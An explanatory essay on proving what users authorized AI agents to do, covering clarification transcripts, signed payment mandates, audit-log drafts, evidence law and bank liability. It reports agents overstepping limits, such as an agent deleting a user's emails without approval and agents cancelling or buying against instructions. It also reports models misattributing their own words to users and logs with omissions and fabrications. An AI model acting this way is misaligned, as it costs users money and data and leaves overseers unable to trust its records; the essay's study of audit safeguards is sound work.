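Two documented cases show a model turning its own text into an instruction: the coffee-service permission and the summary that changed a request like Yue's into an order to delete. Shen and colleagues had a related problem early on, when GPT-4o confused the interviewer's speech with the interviewee's. But nobody seems to have measured how often agents tell users "you said" about something the agent wrote.

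Models can lose track of whose text is whose. In *Mine or Yours?* (2026), researchers linked one model directly to another's memory, so that the two sets of information overlapped instead of arriving as separate messages. The model then gave the other's assignment as its own in about half its answers, which never happened without the link. No users took part, so the result bears only indirectly on clarification records, but it gives some reason to keep a speaker label on every line an agent stores. Software could also check stored phrases against the transcript, as in Sharfuddin and Breaux's method.

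### Asking the agent afterwards

After the deletions, Yue asked her agent whether it remembered being told not to act until she approved. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This seems to conflict with Yue's view that compaction had removed the instruction. But her question had just restated the rule, so the agent could have agreed without any other trace of it. It might also have reread a saved transcript, or Yue's diagnosis might have been wrong.

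The agent then saved a rule to its memory to "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". The rule was sensible, but an auditor who found it without a date might think it was already in place when the agent deleted the emails.

An agent that explains "I cancelled it because you told me to" is making a claim about what caused its action, and such claims from models are unreliable. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested eleven leading models on questions where a user had suggested an answer. Nine of them credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5.5 credited it in 55% of those cases, but also in 23% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. It was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to credit a suggestion that had changed its answer as one that hadn't. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 71% and 65%, a ratio of only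 1.1.

Notes made before the answer may be somewhat better. The same researchers trained a model to acknowledge such influences in its reasoning. Its reasoning scored 0.74, where guessing scores 0.50, but its final answers did no better than guessing.

### Which text to use for what

The transcript is the best evidence of what the user authorized, because it contains both the agent's question and the user's answer in their original words. The working text is evidence of why the agent acted as it did. An auditor should use the later account only to find things to check in the transcript and the working text.

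Comparing the transcript with the working text can also help locate the fault. Suppose the user wrote "leave anything to do with backups alone", and the agent cancelled the storage plan anyway. The restriction was probably lost during compaction if it is missing from the summary, but if it is there, the model disregarded it. The difference matters to a company trying to fix its product, but it should make little difference to the user's claim. A human agent who lost the principal's letter could hardly argue that the restriction in it no longer applied.

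The comparison is possible only if the company keeps both texts, including each version of the summary or memory that the agent later replaced. Salle and colleagues tested a harness that saved the full history to a file before every compaction. This didn't improve the agents' work, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on one set of tasks. A company that cares only about performance therefore has little reason to give its agents such a file, but it could keep one that only auditors see. Signatures and tamper-evident logs could help show whether anyone had altered it.

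Even a complete transcript needs careful reading. When Cerruti and colleagues gave the executors the raw history instead of a memory, the executors carried out none of the unauthorized requests in purchasing, but 13.0% of those in finance and 33.6% of those in cybersecurity. An auditor who has an AI model review a long transcript should ask it to quote the passages it relied on, then check them against the original and look for later messages that revised them.

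## Tying an answer to the action that follows

Suppose the company keeps a perfect transcript that contains the user's yes to the question about 90 days, and the storage company's records show that the plan ended an hour later. Neither record shows that the agent cancelled the plan because of that yes. The agent might have acted on an error in its memory or on an instruction someone planted in an email. The three accurate records of Luitel's shirt purchase had a similar gap.

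Ordinary software has less trouble with this because people operate it with buttons and forms. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes such inputs as "a clear, auditable grant of intent". Someone who presses "Cancel plan" on the storage company's website chooses the action and triggers it with the same click. An agent has to work out what it may do from a sentence, a forwarded email or a photo of an invoice, none of which another company's software can easily check.

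### From a yes to a limit that software can check

Engineers have proposed turning the user's answer into something almost as definite as a click. The main designs broadly follow these steps:

1. The agent rewrites the answer as explicit limits, such as "cancel subscriptions last opened more than 90 days ago, today only".
2. Separate software, which the agent can't alter, shows those limits to the user.
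3. The user approves them, and the user's device signs them.
4. Before an action takes effect, software outside the agent checks it against the signed limits and refuses it if it doesn't fit.
5. The parties store the signed limits with a receipt for the action.

The user's meaning is most likely to be lost when the agent rewrites the answer. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that rules translated from ordinary language are correct only if the translation preserves the intended restriction. Showing the limits on a separate screen stops the agent from describing one thing and submitting another. But if the agent wrote "opened" where the user had said "use", the screen will still show "opened".

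The check has to happen where the agent can't skip it. In one design Zhou and Zhang describe, a custodian holds the user's login details and carries out only the operation the user approved. In the subscription example, the agent would never have the password to the storage account.

### Hashes and signatures

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a text. One common method, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing "90 days" to "60 days" produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. Anyone who kept the hash of a document can therefore check later whether a copy is identical to the original, but can't recover a lost document from its hash.

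A *digital signature* relies on a pair of keys. The private key stays on the user's phone, while anyone can have the public key. The phone calculates the signature from the private key and the hash of the limits. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the private key was used to sign exactly this text. Passkeys, which many people now use instead of passwords, work this way.

A valid signature shows that a particular device signed a particular text, usually after someone unlocked the device with a fingerprint or a PIN, but it doesn't show what was on the screen. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out that a passkey signs the data it receives without displaying it, so the user sees only what the page shows. The signature is therefore reliable evidence of what the user agreed to only if the software that drew the page showed the signed data accurately.

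Most agents don't yet produce an approval record that a third party can verify. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents, and found that none did.

### Logs that reveal changes

A signature protects one document, but a dispute may depend on the order of several events. In a *hash-chained log*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

- Entry 1: the agent asks about 90 days.
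- Entry 2: the user says yes, plus the hash of entry 1.
- Entry 3: the agent cancels the storage plan, plus the hash of entry 2.

If someone later rewrites the question in entry 1, that entry's hash no longer matches the one recorded in entry 2. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hashes in every later entry. That takes almost no time for a company that controls the whole log, so the chain alone offers little protection against that company. The usual remedy is to regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, because a rewritten log would no longer match the outsider's copy.

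A chain also can't correct a false entry, so if the agent logs an approval before the user has replied, the log will preserve that mistake.

### The European rule for payments

European payment law already ties an approval to what the payer saw. Technical standards from 2018, which Kodathala and colleagues summarize, require the code that authenticates a remote payment to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. This is called *dynamic linking*. If someone approves a payment of €40 to a bookshop, a thief who intercepts the code can't use it to send €400 somewhere else.

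Payments are an easy case, though, because the amount and the payee cover most of what a payer needs to know. A request to cancel a storage plan has neither, and it may not mention the backups. Dynamic linking also doesn't help people who approve accurate details for a bad reason, as with Fiona Philipp, whose £700,000 went where she had told her bank to send it.

### AP2's open and closed mandates

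The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies a similar idea to purchases by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since handed further work on the specification to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. It centers on the *mandate*, a digitally signed statement of what a user allowed an agent to buy or do and within what limits. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the core specification, defines two types of mandate, each of which can be open or closed.

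| | Open: the user sets limits | Closed: the purchase is final |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate, for the merchant | Permitted shops and items | One basket, which the merchant has signed |
| Payment mandate, for the payment companies | Permitted amounts, payees, cards and dates | One amount, payee and card, tied to that basket |

When the user is present, they see the final basket and approve it directly. The approval screen has to come from what AP2 calls a *trusted surface*, which must run on ordinary code with no language model. This surface could be a browser, a bank's app or a fixed part of the agent's own app.

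When the user won't be present, as with "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100", the agent must first "repeat back" what it thinks it should buy. The user confirms this, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface creates open mandates that name the agent's public key. The agent later signs closed mandates with its key and presents them along with the open ones. The merchant and the payment companies then check that the purchase fits the limits. In AP2's sample data, the open mandates last an hour and allow one pair of sneakers from one shop for up to $200. The agent signs for a $199 pair 19 seconds later.

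The closed payment mandate contains the hash of the merchant's signed basket, each closed mandate contains the hash of the open one it relies on, and each receipt contains the hash of a closed mandate. An investigator can follow these hashes from a charge back to the limits that permitted it. Luitel's user had told the agent not to buy a shirt, so the agent should have had no mandate to present, and a shop that required one would have refused the order.

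### Whose signature it is

A mandate under AP2 can be signed by either the user or the agent's supplier. The user signs with the key of a digital credential, perhaps from a bank. The supplier obtains the user's consent in its own app, then signs with its own key. A merchant who trusts the supplier may accept either signature.

The difference matters much more in a dispute between the user and the supplier. If the supplier signed, its signature proves only that the supplier recorded the user's consent, and the user may deny having given it. The sample open mandates in AP2's documentation use this arrangement, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a signed mandate was signed by the user.

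A signed limit can also be unclear. AP2 defines the maximum in an amount limit as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. If two companies read a limit in different units, one could allow a hundred times as much as the other, and the signature would be valid in both cases.

### What happens to the dialogue

The agent works out what the user wants, a step that is "outside of the scope" of the AP2 specification, and then drafts the mandates. The mandates have fields for the result, such as shops, items and amounts, but none for the user's original request, the agent's questions or the user's answers. This is partly deliberate, since AP2 is designed to keep users' prompts private from the other companies involved.

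Once all signatures and hashes check out, AP2 treats the mandates as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. This evidence covers the final screen at most. If a leading question persuaded the user before that screen appeared, the mandate would look the same as if they had asked for the purchase unprompted. AP2 also does not specify how long anyone must keep the mandates or how an investigator would obtain them.

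### Mastercard's three layers

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) is a draft specification (version 0.1) for the same kind of evidence. It arranges the signatures in three layers.

| Signed by | What it contains | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| The company that issues the card credential | The user's identity, card and device key | About a year |
| The user's device | A final purchase, or limits and the agent's key | About 15 minutes for a purchase, 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
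| The agent, if it buys alone | The final purchase | About 5 minutes |

The agent's layer has two halves, the payment details for the card network and the basket for the merchant, and a shared hash shows that they belong together. Because the user's device always signs the limits, this arrangement provides better evidence than a mandate signed only by the agent's supplier, both against the user and, if the agent exceeded the limits, in the user's favor.

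One of Mastercard's examples is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Software can enforce the $300 limit and the shop. Product names, brands, colors and sizes are for information only, so a racket of the wrong size could pass the software's checks.

Mastercard's overview of the format lists the user's limits but no place for the agent's questions. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) says the format carries the user's open-ended instructions but does not claim to enforce them. An auditor might therefore find the words "subscriptions I don't use" next to a 90-day limit and notice a mismatch that a mandate with only the limit would hide. The specification does not cover dispute resolution.

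### Draft standards for audit records

In 2026, several people proposed broader formats that would cover deleting files and sending emails as well as buying things. They submitted these as individual drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, which carries no endorsement and expires within six months unless renewed or replaced. None of the drafts below is a standard.

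The proposal most relevant to clarification dialogues is *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), by engineers at Ericsson and the research institute Fraunhofer SIT. It links four kinds of record: conversations with the user, actions, delegations to other agents, and changes in what the agent may do. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a single hash-chained log that the agent produces. The version of the first paper described here expired in November 2026, and that of the second in September 2026.

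| | Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the dialogue | Kept, in an interaction record | Not kept, only hashes |
| Who makes the records | The user's software, the agent and outside services | The agent |
| Who signs | A separate auditing service, and optionally the others | The agent, optionally |
| A user's approval | A record of permissions before and after | No record type of its own |

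Kuehlewind and Birkholz separate the audit store from the agent because an agent's log of its own actions is weak evidence to an outsider. For consequential actions, they also want the records registered in a *transparency log*, a public or shared list that nobody can rewrite without being detected. To protect privacy, the list can hold only a hash, with the conversation stored elsewhere. They acknowledge that the design fails if everyone involved colludes, or if an outside service refuses to record what happened.

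The sample records show why the order of events matters. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00. In another with the same tracking number, a user first gives the agent permission to write to the calendar at 10:02. The samples probably aren't meant to describe the same events, but if they did, the agent would have acted two minutes before it had permission. Many of the AuthorizationBench agents that overstepped asked their first question too late, and records in this form would make that easy to see.

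Sharif's format is simpler to adopt but much less useful for showing what a user authorized. It prohibits storing the agent's raw inputs and outputs in the log, so a company that wants to keep the dialogue has to store it in a separate system. If that copy is lost, the dialogue can't be recovered from the hash. Hashing also does little to hide a very short answer, because anyone can calculate the hash of "yes" and check whether it matches. Even then, they can't tell from the match what the question was.

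An auditor would also have to read the labels carefully. In Sharif's sample log of a payment agent transferring £500, one entry records a decision to "approve" with a confidence of 0.97. The agent made that decision itself, and none of the six entries shows a person approving anything.

If someone exercises a legal right to have data erased, Sharif would replace the entry with a *tombstone*, which keeps the entry's place in the chain and its original hash, and gives the reason for the deletion. The tombstone proves that an entry existed, and anyone who still has a copy of the original could show that it matches the hash.

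A separate draft, IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), covers the conversations themselves. Kuehlewind and Birkholz name its format as their main candidate for storing what users and agents say to each other. A company could perhaps keep conversations in that format and link them to signed mandates, but no current standard requires this.

### The subscription request as a mandate

Cancelling a subscription isn't a purchase, so neither AP2's mandates nor Mastercard's cover it. But AP2 allows for new types of mandate and new limits, as long as each limit has a name, a data format and a procedure for checking it. A cancellation mandate based on the exchange might look like this:

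| Words in the exchange | Limit in the mandate | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Cancel" | Cancellations only | Yes |
| "the subscriptions" | Plans billed to this user | Yes, from billing records |
| "I don't use" | None | No |
| "haven't opened in 90 days" | Last opened more than 90 days ago | Yes, with a reliable date |

The mandate omits "don't use" because nobody can write a procedure to decide whether it applies. The storage plan then meets every remaining limit. The user's phone signs the mandate, the storage company checks it, and all the hashes match. The user still loses $400, and the evidence no longer includes the only words that would have protected the plan.

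Even the 90-day limit is ambiguous. The user had never opened the storage plan, so its "last opened" date is blank, and a programmer has to decide whether a blank counts as more than 90 days ago. If it does, the agent could also cancel a plan the user took out yesterday and hasn't opened yet. The user probably wouldn't know about this choice.

The date must also come from a source other than the agent, or the check only confirms what the agent claims. A May 2026 draft submitted to the IETF points out that Verifiable Intent's limits cover the transaction but not the state of the world when it takes place. The draft proposes a separate set of limits for such outside conditions, and a last-opened date would be one of them. The storage company has the best records of when the user opened the plan and when the last backup ran. But it would lose a customer, so it has a reason to look for grounds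 to refuse.

There are several ways to preserve more of the user's meaning:

- **Use a better measure.** "No activity for 90 days, including automatic backups" would have saved the storage plan. It might also keep a music service that the user has forgotten but whose app updates itself every night.
- **Name the subscriptions.** Software can check seven names exactly, and the user can see that the storage plan is one of them. The agent then has to show the list before it gets approval, and the user has to read it.
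- **Leave a limit that software can't check.** Under AP2, a company that receives a limit it doesn't recognize must treat it as failing, and it can respond by asking for the user's direct approval. A limit such as "the user confirms this plan is not in use" would therefore bring the user back for each cancellation. This is probably worth the trouble for a storage plan but not for a magazine.
- **Tie the mandate to the transcript.** The mandate could include a hash of the whole dialogue. Other companies would learn nothing about the conversation, provided the software added some random characters before hashing it. In a dispute, the user or the supplier could produce the transcript and prove that it was the one behind the mandate.

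Tying the mandate to the transcript would take very little work, and it would let an auditor see the phrase "I don't use" even though no software could enforce it. This only works if the transcript is kept, so the user should get a copy too.

### Can anyone verify intent?

Bhatia and Neuman, of the University of Southern California, object to the whole idea of "verified" intent. They argue that software can calculate beforehand, and confirm afterwards, whether an action follows rules such as a budget limit, because the question has a yes-or-no answer. Software can't determine in the same way whether the action does what the user wanted, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe what was in the user's mind. Feedback after the event is a poor substitute, since people judge a decision partly by how it turned out; a user might not mind losing their backups, for example, if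 their laptop never fails.

On this view, any claim about intent is an estimate, and calling it verified is a category error. Bhatia and Neuman accept that the cryptography in Verifiable Intent is sound and that it binds only things like the amount, the merchant and the time window. They object to the name because they think it could lead auditors, regulators and users to believe that the harder problem of establishing intent is solved.

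A signed limit only has to prove what the user approved, not what they intended, and that proof is still valuable. Agency law doesn't depend on a principal's private wishes either, and a signed limit of $300 is strong evidence of what the user told the agent. If the agent spends $400, it has gone too far, whatever the user was thinking. IETF's *Cedulon* (2026), an individual draft on auditing agents' payments, states the principle that a bundle of evidence "must not claim more than its signatures cover".

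This reply defends the designs better than it defends their makers' descriptions of them. AP2's documentation offers "non-repudiable proof of intent" as the answer to agents that misread their users. A mandate limits the damage a misreading can cause, but it can't reveal the misreading if the agent wrote the mistaken rule into the mandate and the user approved it. *Signed limits* would be a more accurate name than *verifiable intent*.

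A signature also doesn't make an answer better evidence of what the user wanted. In the earlier example, a yes to the leading question about the storage plan meant a 62% chance that the user wanted to cancel it. If every user who says yes also signs, the chance is still 62%. The signature rules out forgery and later changes to the text, but the yes was weak evidence because the question was leading.

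Bhatia and Neuman would have systems report a pass or fail for the rules and, separately, a score, presented as uncertain, for how well the action fits the user's intent. The harder an action is to undo, the higher the score it should need. For the storage plan, the report might be "within limits: yes; matches what the user wanted: 62%", and the agent would stop and ask, because deleted backups may be impossible to recover.

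Bhatia and Neuman say that designers have nothing reliable to calibrate the 62% score against, because approval rates and feedback measure what users will tolerate. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since a company could ask some users a neutral question about each plan well before the agent raises the subject, then compare their answers with the agent's scores. The comparison could show that plans scored at 62% are unwanted only 40% of the time, though it wouldn't reveal any one user's intent for certain. Bhatia and Neuman also warn that a demanding threshold would produce more prompts and so more approval fatigue.

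A stored score would help an auditor by showing how sure the agent was before anyone knew the outcome. Companies may be reluctant to keep one for the same reason, since it would be hard to explain a log showing that the agent was 62% sure and still deleted the only backup.

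## Using the record in an audit or a dispute

An auditor and a judge may read the same clarification records for different purposes. The auditor might review 10,000 cancellations to learn how often the agent asked, how it worded its questions and whether users' answers authorized what it did. A few unclear cases would have little effect on the findings. The judge has one cancellation and a $400 claim, and must decide who pays even if the record is unclear.

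### Claims that an audit can settle

Suppose a company says of its subscription agent, "A person approves every cancellation." Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a statement until the company specifies four things:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes each one
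- the rule for reaching a verdict

The company has to settle all four before the auditor reaches a verdict, so that nobody can pick a rule to suit the results. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim about every action. A single proven violation *contradicts* the claim. To *support* it, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every action and that every action complied. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor reports which record is missing.

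Zhao gives the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment on a separate authorization server before the agent sends anything. For one email, the logs of the agent, the server and the mail gateway all agree, so the email complied. For another, the user had confirmed the email in the agent's chat window but the server held no approval, which contradicts the firm's claim that every email that month complied. A third email can't be decided because the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage, and the approval may have been in that hour. Reporting a violation would therefore be a mistake.

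The chat confirmation fails only because this firm's policy required an approval on the server. Under agency law, a yes in a chat window can authorize an email. An auditor's finding that an action broke the policy therefore doesn't prove that the user hadn't authorized it. Zhao also leaves legal responsibility out of the verdicts.

The same method gives mixed results for claims about the subscription agent.

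| Company's claim | Records that could settle it | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asked before every cancellation | The dialogues, checked against the subscription companies' own records | Whether the questions were any good |
| A person approved each plan by name | Approvals stored on a separate server with the plan's name | Whether the person understood the consequences |
| The agent cancels only plans unopened for 90 days | The rule in force and each plan's last-opened date | Whether 90 days was a sensible test |
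| The agent cancels only plans the user doesn't use | None, until someone defines "use" | What the user meant by "use" |

### Why a log can't prove that it is complete

Suppose the agent's log lists two cancellations, both with approvals. The agent may have cancelled only those two plans, or it may also have cancelled a third without asking and never logged it. The company's claim is true in the first case and false in the second, but the log is the same in both. Any rule that relies on the log alone must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and the only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable".

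Signing the log or chaining its entries with hashes doesn't reveal an entry that was never logged, because there is nothing to verify. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

The auditor therefore needs a record that the agent and its operator don't write. For subscriptions, the companies that received the cancellations have one. The auditor should compare their records with the agent's log. A cancellation that appears only in the companies' records suggests an unrecorded action, and one that appears only in the log suggests that the agent logged something it never did. The comparison may not explain every mismatch. In Zhao's example, the gateway shows four emails and the agent's log shows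 three, but a person may have sent the fourth from the same account.

Zhao's proofs assume that the outside record is accurate and that an approval from a signed-in account came from its owner. Both assumptions are reasonable for a firm's mail server but weaker for a family's shared laptop. Zhao invented the records in the example and did not test the method on a working agent.

### What a sample can show

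Few auditors will read 10,000 dialogues. If 1% of the cancellations lacked a proper approval, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So an auditor who checks 300 and finds no problem can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. That doesn't show that every cancellation was approved, since at a rate just under 1%, the agent would still have cancelled almost 100 users' plans without permission. The auditor should also draw the sample from the subscription companies' records, because a sample from the agent's log can't include actions the agent didn't log.

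Audit results can also help in a later dispute. If an audit with randomly assigned questions had found that 60% of users who didn't want the action still said yes to the agent's wording, a judge could give less weight to the yes from the user in the dispute.

### Who holds the record and for how long

The agent's supplier usually holds the record of the dialogue, the storage company holds the record of the cancellation, and a bank or card company holds the record of any payment. The user may have a chat history that the supplier can change or remove. Luitel points out that each company also has its own identifiers and rules on how long to keep records.

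The periods involved vary a great deal.

| What the period governs | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's usual limit, as of 2025, for erasing a chat after the user deletes it | 30 days |
| Reporting an error on a US bank or credit card statement | 60 days |
| Minimum storage of logs from high-risk systems under the EU AI Act | 6 months |
| Suing on a written contract in California | 4 years |
| Suing on a contract in New York | 6 years |

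A user might discover the missing backups when their laptop fails eight months later. They would still have years to sue, but the supplier might have erased the conversation long before then.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a user in the European Union can demand a copy of their personal data, which the company must normally provide within a month. California gives its residents a similar right against larger companies. In a US federal lawsuit, each side can require the other to produce relevant documents and can subpoena outsiders such as the storage company. A $400 claim would more likely go to a small claims court or to arbitration, where the user has fewer ways to obtain documents, so it may be better to ask for the data before suing.

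Privacy law also gives people rights to have their data deleted, and they have good reasons to use them. A dialogue about subscriptions can reveal that the user, or someone else in the household, uses a dating service or a therapy app. The GDPR lets a company refuse deletion where it needs the data for legal claims. A less well-known provision lets a person require a company to keep data it no longer needs, if the person needs it for a claim. A user who suspects a problem should make that request first.

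Courts can also override deletion. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased, including ones deleted by users, most of whom had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September.

A US company that doesn't expect a lawsuit can usually delete old chats on a regular schedule. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allow sanctions when a party loses electronic records that it should have preserved because it expected litigation. Even then, a judge may presume that a lost record was unfavorable to the party only if the party destroyed it to keep it from the other side. This rule helps the user less than agency law's presumption against an agent who keeps no accounts.

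The supplier could resolve much of the conflict between privacy and proof by keeping less of the conversation and sharing what it keeps with the user sooner. It could store the request, the question, the options, the answer and whatever the agent had read about that plan, and delete the rest. Luitel suggests sending the user a plain-language receipt after each task. If the receipt included the exact question and answer, the user could keep the evidence for as long as they liked.

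### Getting the record into a US court

In a federal court, the Federal Rules of Evidence determine whether a judge or jury may consider the record. Most states have similar rules, but small claims courts and arbitrators often apply them loosely.

*Authentication* means showing that the record is what its owner claims. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach that conclusion. An engineer could explain how the logging system works, or a qualified person could certify the record in writing under Rule 902, which also allows them to certify a copy by comparing its hash with the original's. These methods don't prove that the user typed "yes" rather than someone else on the same laptop.

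*Hearsay* is a statement that a person made outside the courtroom and that someone offers as proof that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it unless an exception applies. This rule should seldom keep out a clarification dialogue:

- The user's "yes" gets in when the company offers it, because a party's own statement is admissible against that party.
- "Cancel the subscriptions I don't use" is an instruction, so it asserts nothing that could be true or false.
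- The agent's question comes from software, and the federal definition covers only statements by people.

If the user had told the agent last week, "I want to keep my backups," that statement would probably be admissible too, under the hearsay exception for statements about a person's current intentions.

The *business records* exception covers records that a company makes as a regular practice, at about the time of the event, from someone with knowledge. A dialogue log fits fairly well if the company records all dialogues automatically. The judge can still exclude the log if the other side shows that its source or method makes it untrustworthy. Evidence that the system regularly logs approvals before users reply would be a good reason to exclude it.

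If the company shows the court only the "yes", Rule 106 lets the user insist on the rest of the exchange where fairness requires it. Rule 1002 generally requires the original or a reliable duplicate to prove what is in a document. A company that wants to use the agent's summary to prove what was said in a dialogue therefore has to account for the missing transcript, and it can't use the summary if it destroyed the transcript in bad faith.

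A separate problem arises when software draws conclusions, because nobody can cross-examine a model. The federal judiciary's proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same evidence would have to pass that test when given by an expert. The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and under the normal timetable the rule couldn't take effect before December 2027.

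The rule probably wouldn't affect a stored question and answer, since copying words requires no expertise. It could well apply to a model's judgment that the exchange authorized the cancellation, or to a score representing a 62% chance that the action matched what the user wanted. A summary falls between these cases, and the proposal's wording doesn't clearly settle whether the rule would apply to it.

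### When the record-keeper wants to win

The supplier would often both keep the record and benefit from it. That doesn't make the record inadmissible, just as banks and telephone companies routinely rely on their own records in court.

Courts are more suspicious of records that a company creates mainly to defend itself. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad tried to use a statement that its engineer had given two days after a crossing accident. The US Supreme Court refused to treat it as a record made in the regular course of business, because it was useful mainly for litigation, not for running trains. An explanation that an agent writes after the user complains resembles the engineer's statement, while a dialogue that is recorded as it happens and needed for the task is much more like an ordinary business record.

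After the record is admitted as evidence, the judge or jury still has to decide how much to believe it. The user's lawyer could ask whether the supplier can edit the log, whether any outsider holds a copy or a hash of it, and whether the supplier has produced the whole conversation or only the part that helps its case. If the supplier has good answers, the log is fairly strong evidence of the words exchanged, even though the supplier has a stake in the dispute.

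### What banks and card companies owe the user

Some users whose agents misspend money will go to their bank before they consider suing a supplier. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, and that the grounds for a dispute differ between credit and debit cards.

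For debit cards and bank transfers, the main US protection is Regulation E. If a consumer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss, their liability for unauthorized transfers is at most $50. The bank also has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorized. But the definition of "unauthorized" excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave access, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official commentary says that the consumer is fully liable even if that person exceeds the authority given. Backbase's *AI in banking* describes someone who hands over their cards so that a friend can buy a sandwich. If the friend buys a Tesla, the bank doesn't have to refund the purchase.

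Whether an AI agent fits this exclusion is untested. Regulation E refers to a "person", which includes a company but not a program. A court could decide that the agent's supplier was the person who received access, or that the agent was the consumer's own tool and the consumer made the transfer. The consumer would bear the loss in both cases. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) describes sharing a password as transferring liability to the consumer under Regulation E.

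The law treats credit cards similarly when the cardholder has given someone else access. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, but the cap doesn't apply if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and, by his account, told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held the cardholder liable.

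Credit card users have extra rights when a merchant fails to deliver what it agreed to, and card networks let banks reverse payments for similar reasons through *chargebacks*. These protections help if a shirt never arrives, but they help much less with the nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend in Wagman's example, because the airline sold exactly what the agent ordered. ChatGPT Wallet preserves card dispute rights, but they weren't designed for purchases where only the agent's judgment was at fault.

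The clarification record therefore matters little between the user and the bank. If the user gave the agent access, proving that they told it not to buy the shirt may not get the money back. The same proof could be decisive in a claim against the agent's supplier. These protections don't help the owner of the lost backups, because the $400 went to a recovery firm that did its job.

### The banks' new terms

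In late 2026 several large US banks moved to make customers explicitly responsible for these losses. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) cites TechCrunch's 18 November report that Citi had changed its online agreement to make customers responsible for what outside AI tools do with their accounts, and for losses if hackers break into those tools. PNC changed its terms the same day, Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning, and JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October. The banks said they would not reverse an automated assistant's transactions, even mistaken ones. Customers can use Citi's own agents without taking on this liability.

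Citi treats everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. Wells Fargo's terms took effect on 24 November, according to the same report.

When an agent exceeds its instructions, such terms may add little to Regulation E, since the customer was probably already liable. The clause about hackers is more doubtful, because a hacker who steals a password from an agent's supplier isn't someone to whom the customer gave access. Federal law also bars banks from using a contract to take away a consumer's rights under these rules, so if a court considers the hacker's transfer unauthorized, the bank's terms can't change that. The customer's carelessness doesn't raise the liability limits either.

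The banks have some legitimate concerns, since they can't see the instructions an outside agent received and didn't choose the agent. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Bank of America is restricting agents while it works out who is liable for payments they authorize, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Albu also reports that lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. That gives banks a commercial reason to discourage outside agents, and Citi's exemption for its own agents makes the risk argument a little less convincing.

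According to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (December 2026), regulators were reportedly examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents are unfair.

### Should a recorded yes shift the loss?

The case for holding users to their recorded approvals is strongest when the user knows something the agent can't find out. For example, the user may be the only one who knows that a rarely opened storage plan holds the last photographs of a relative. Holding users firmly to their approvals also gives suppliers a reason to ask questions and keep the answers, and makes it harder for users to disown decisions they later regret. If suppliers had to pay for every approval a user regretted, they would charge more or refuse to offer agents for anything important.

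However, the supplier writes the question and can test it on thousands of people. Suppose 1,000 users have the storage plan from the example, and half want to keep it. With the invented figures used earlier, the leading question would cause 300 unwanted cancellations and the neutral one 50. At $400 per unwanted cancellation, switching to the neutral question would save users $100,000. If the supplier has to cover those losses, it has a good reason to spend $5,000 on finding the better wording. If any yes protects the supplier, it has no financial reason to do so, and if it also earns more from completed cancellations, it has a reason to keep the leading question.

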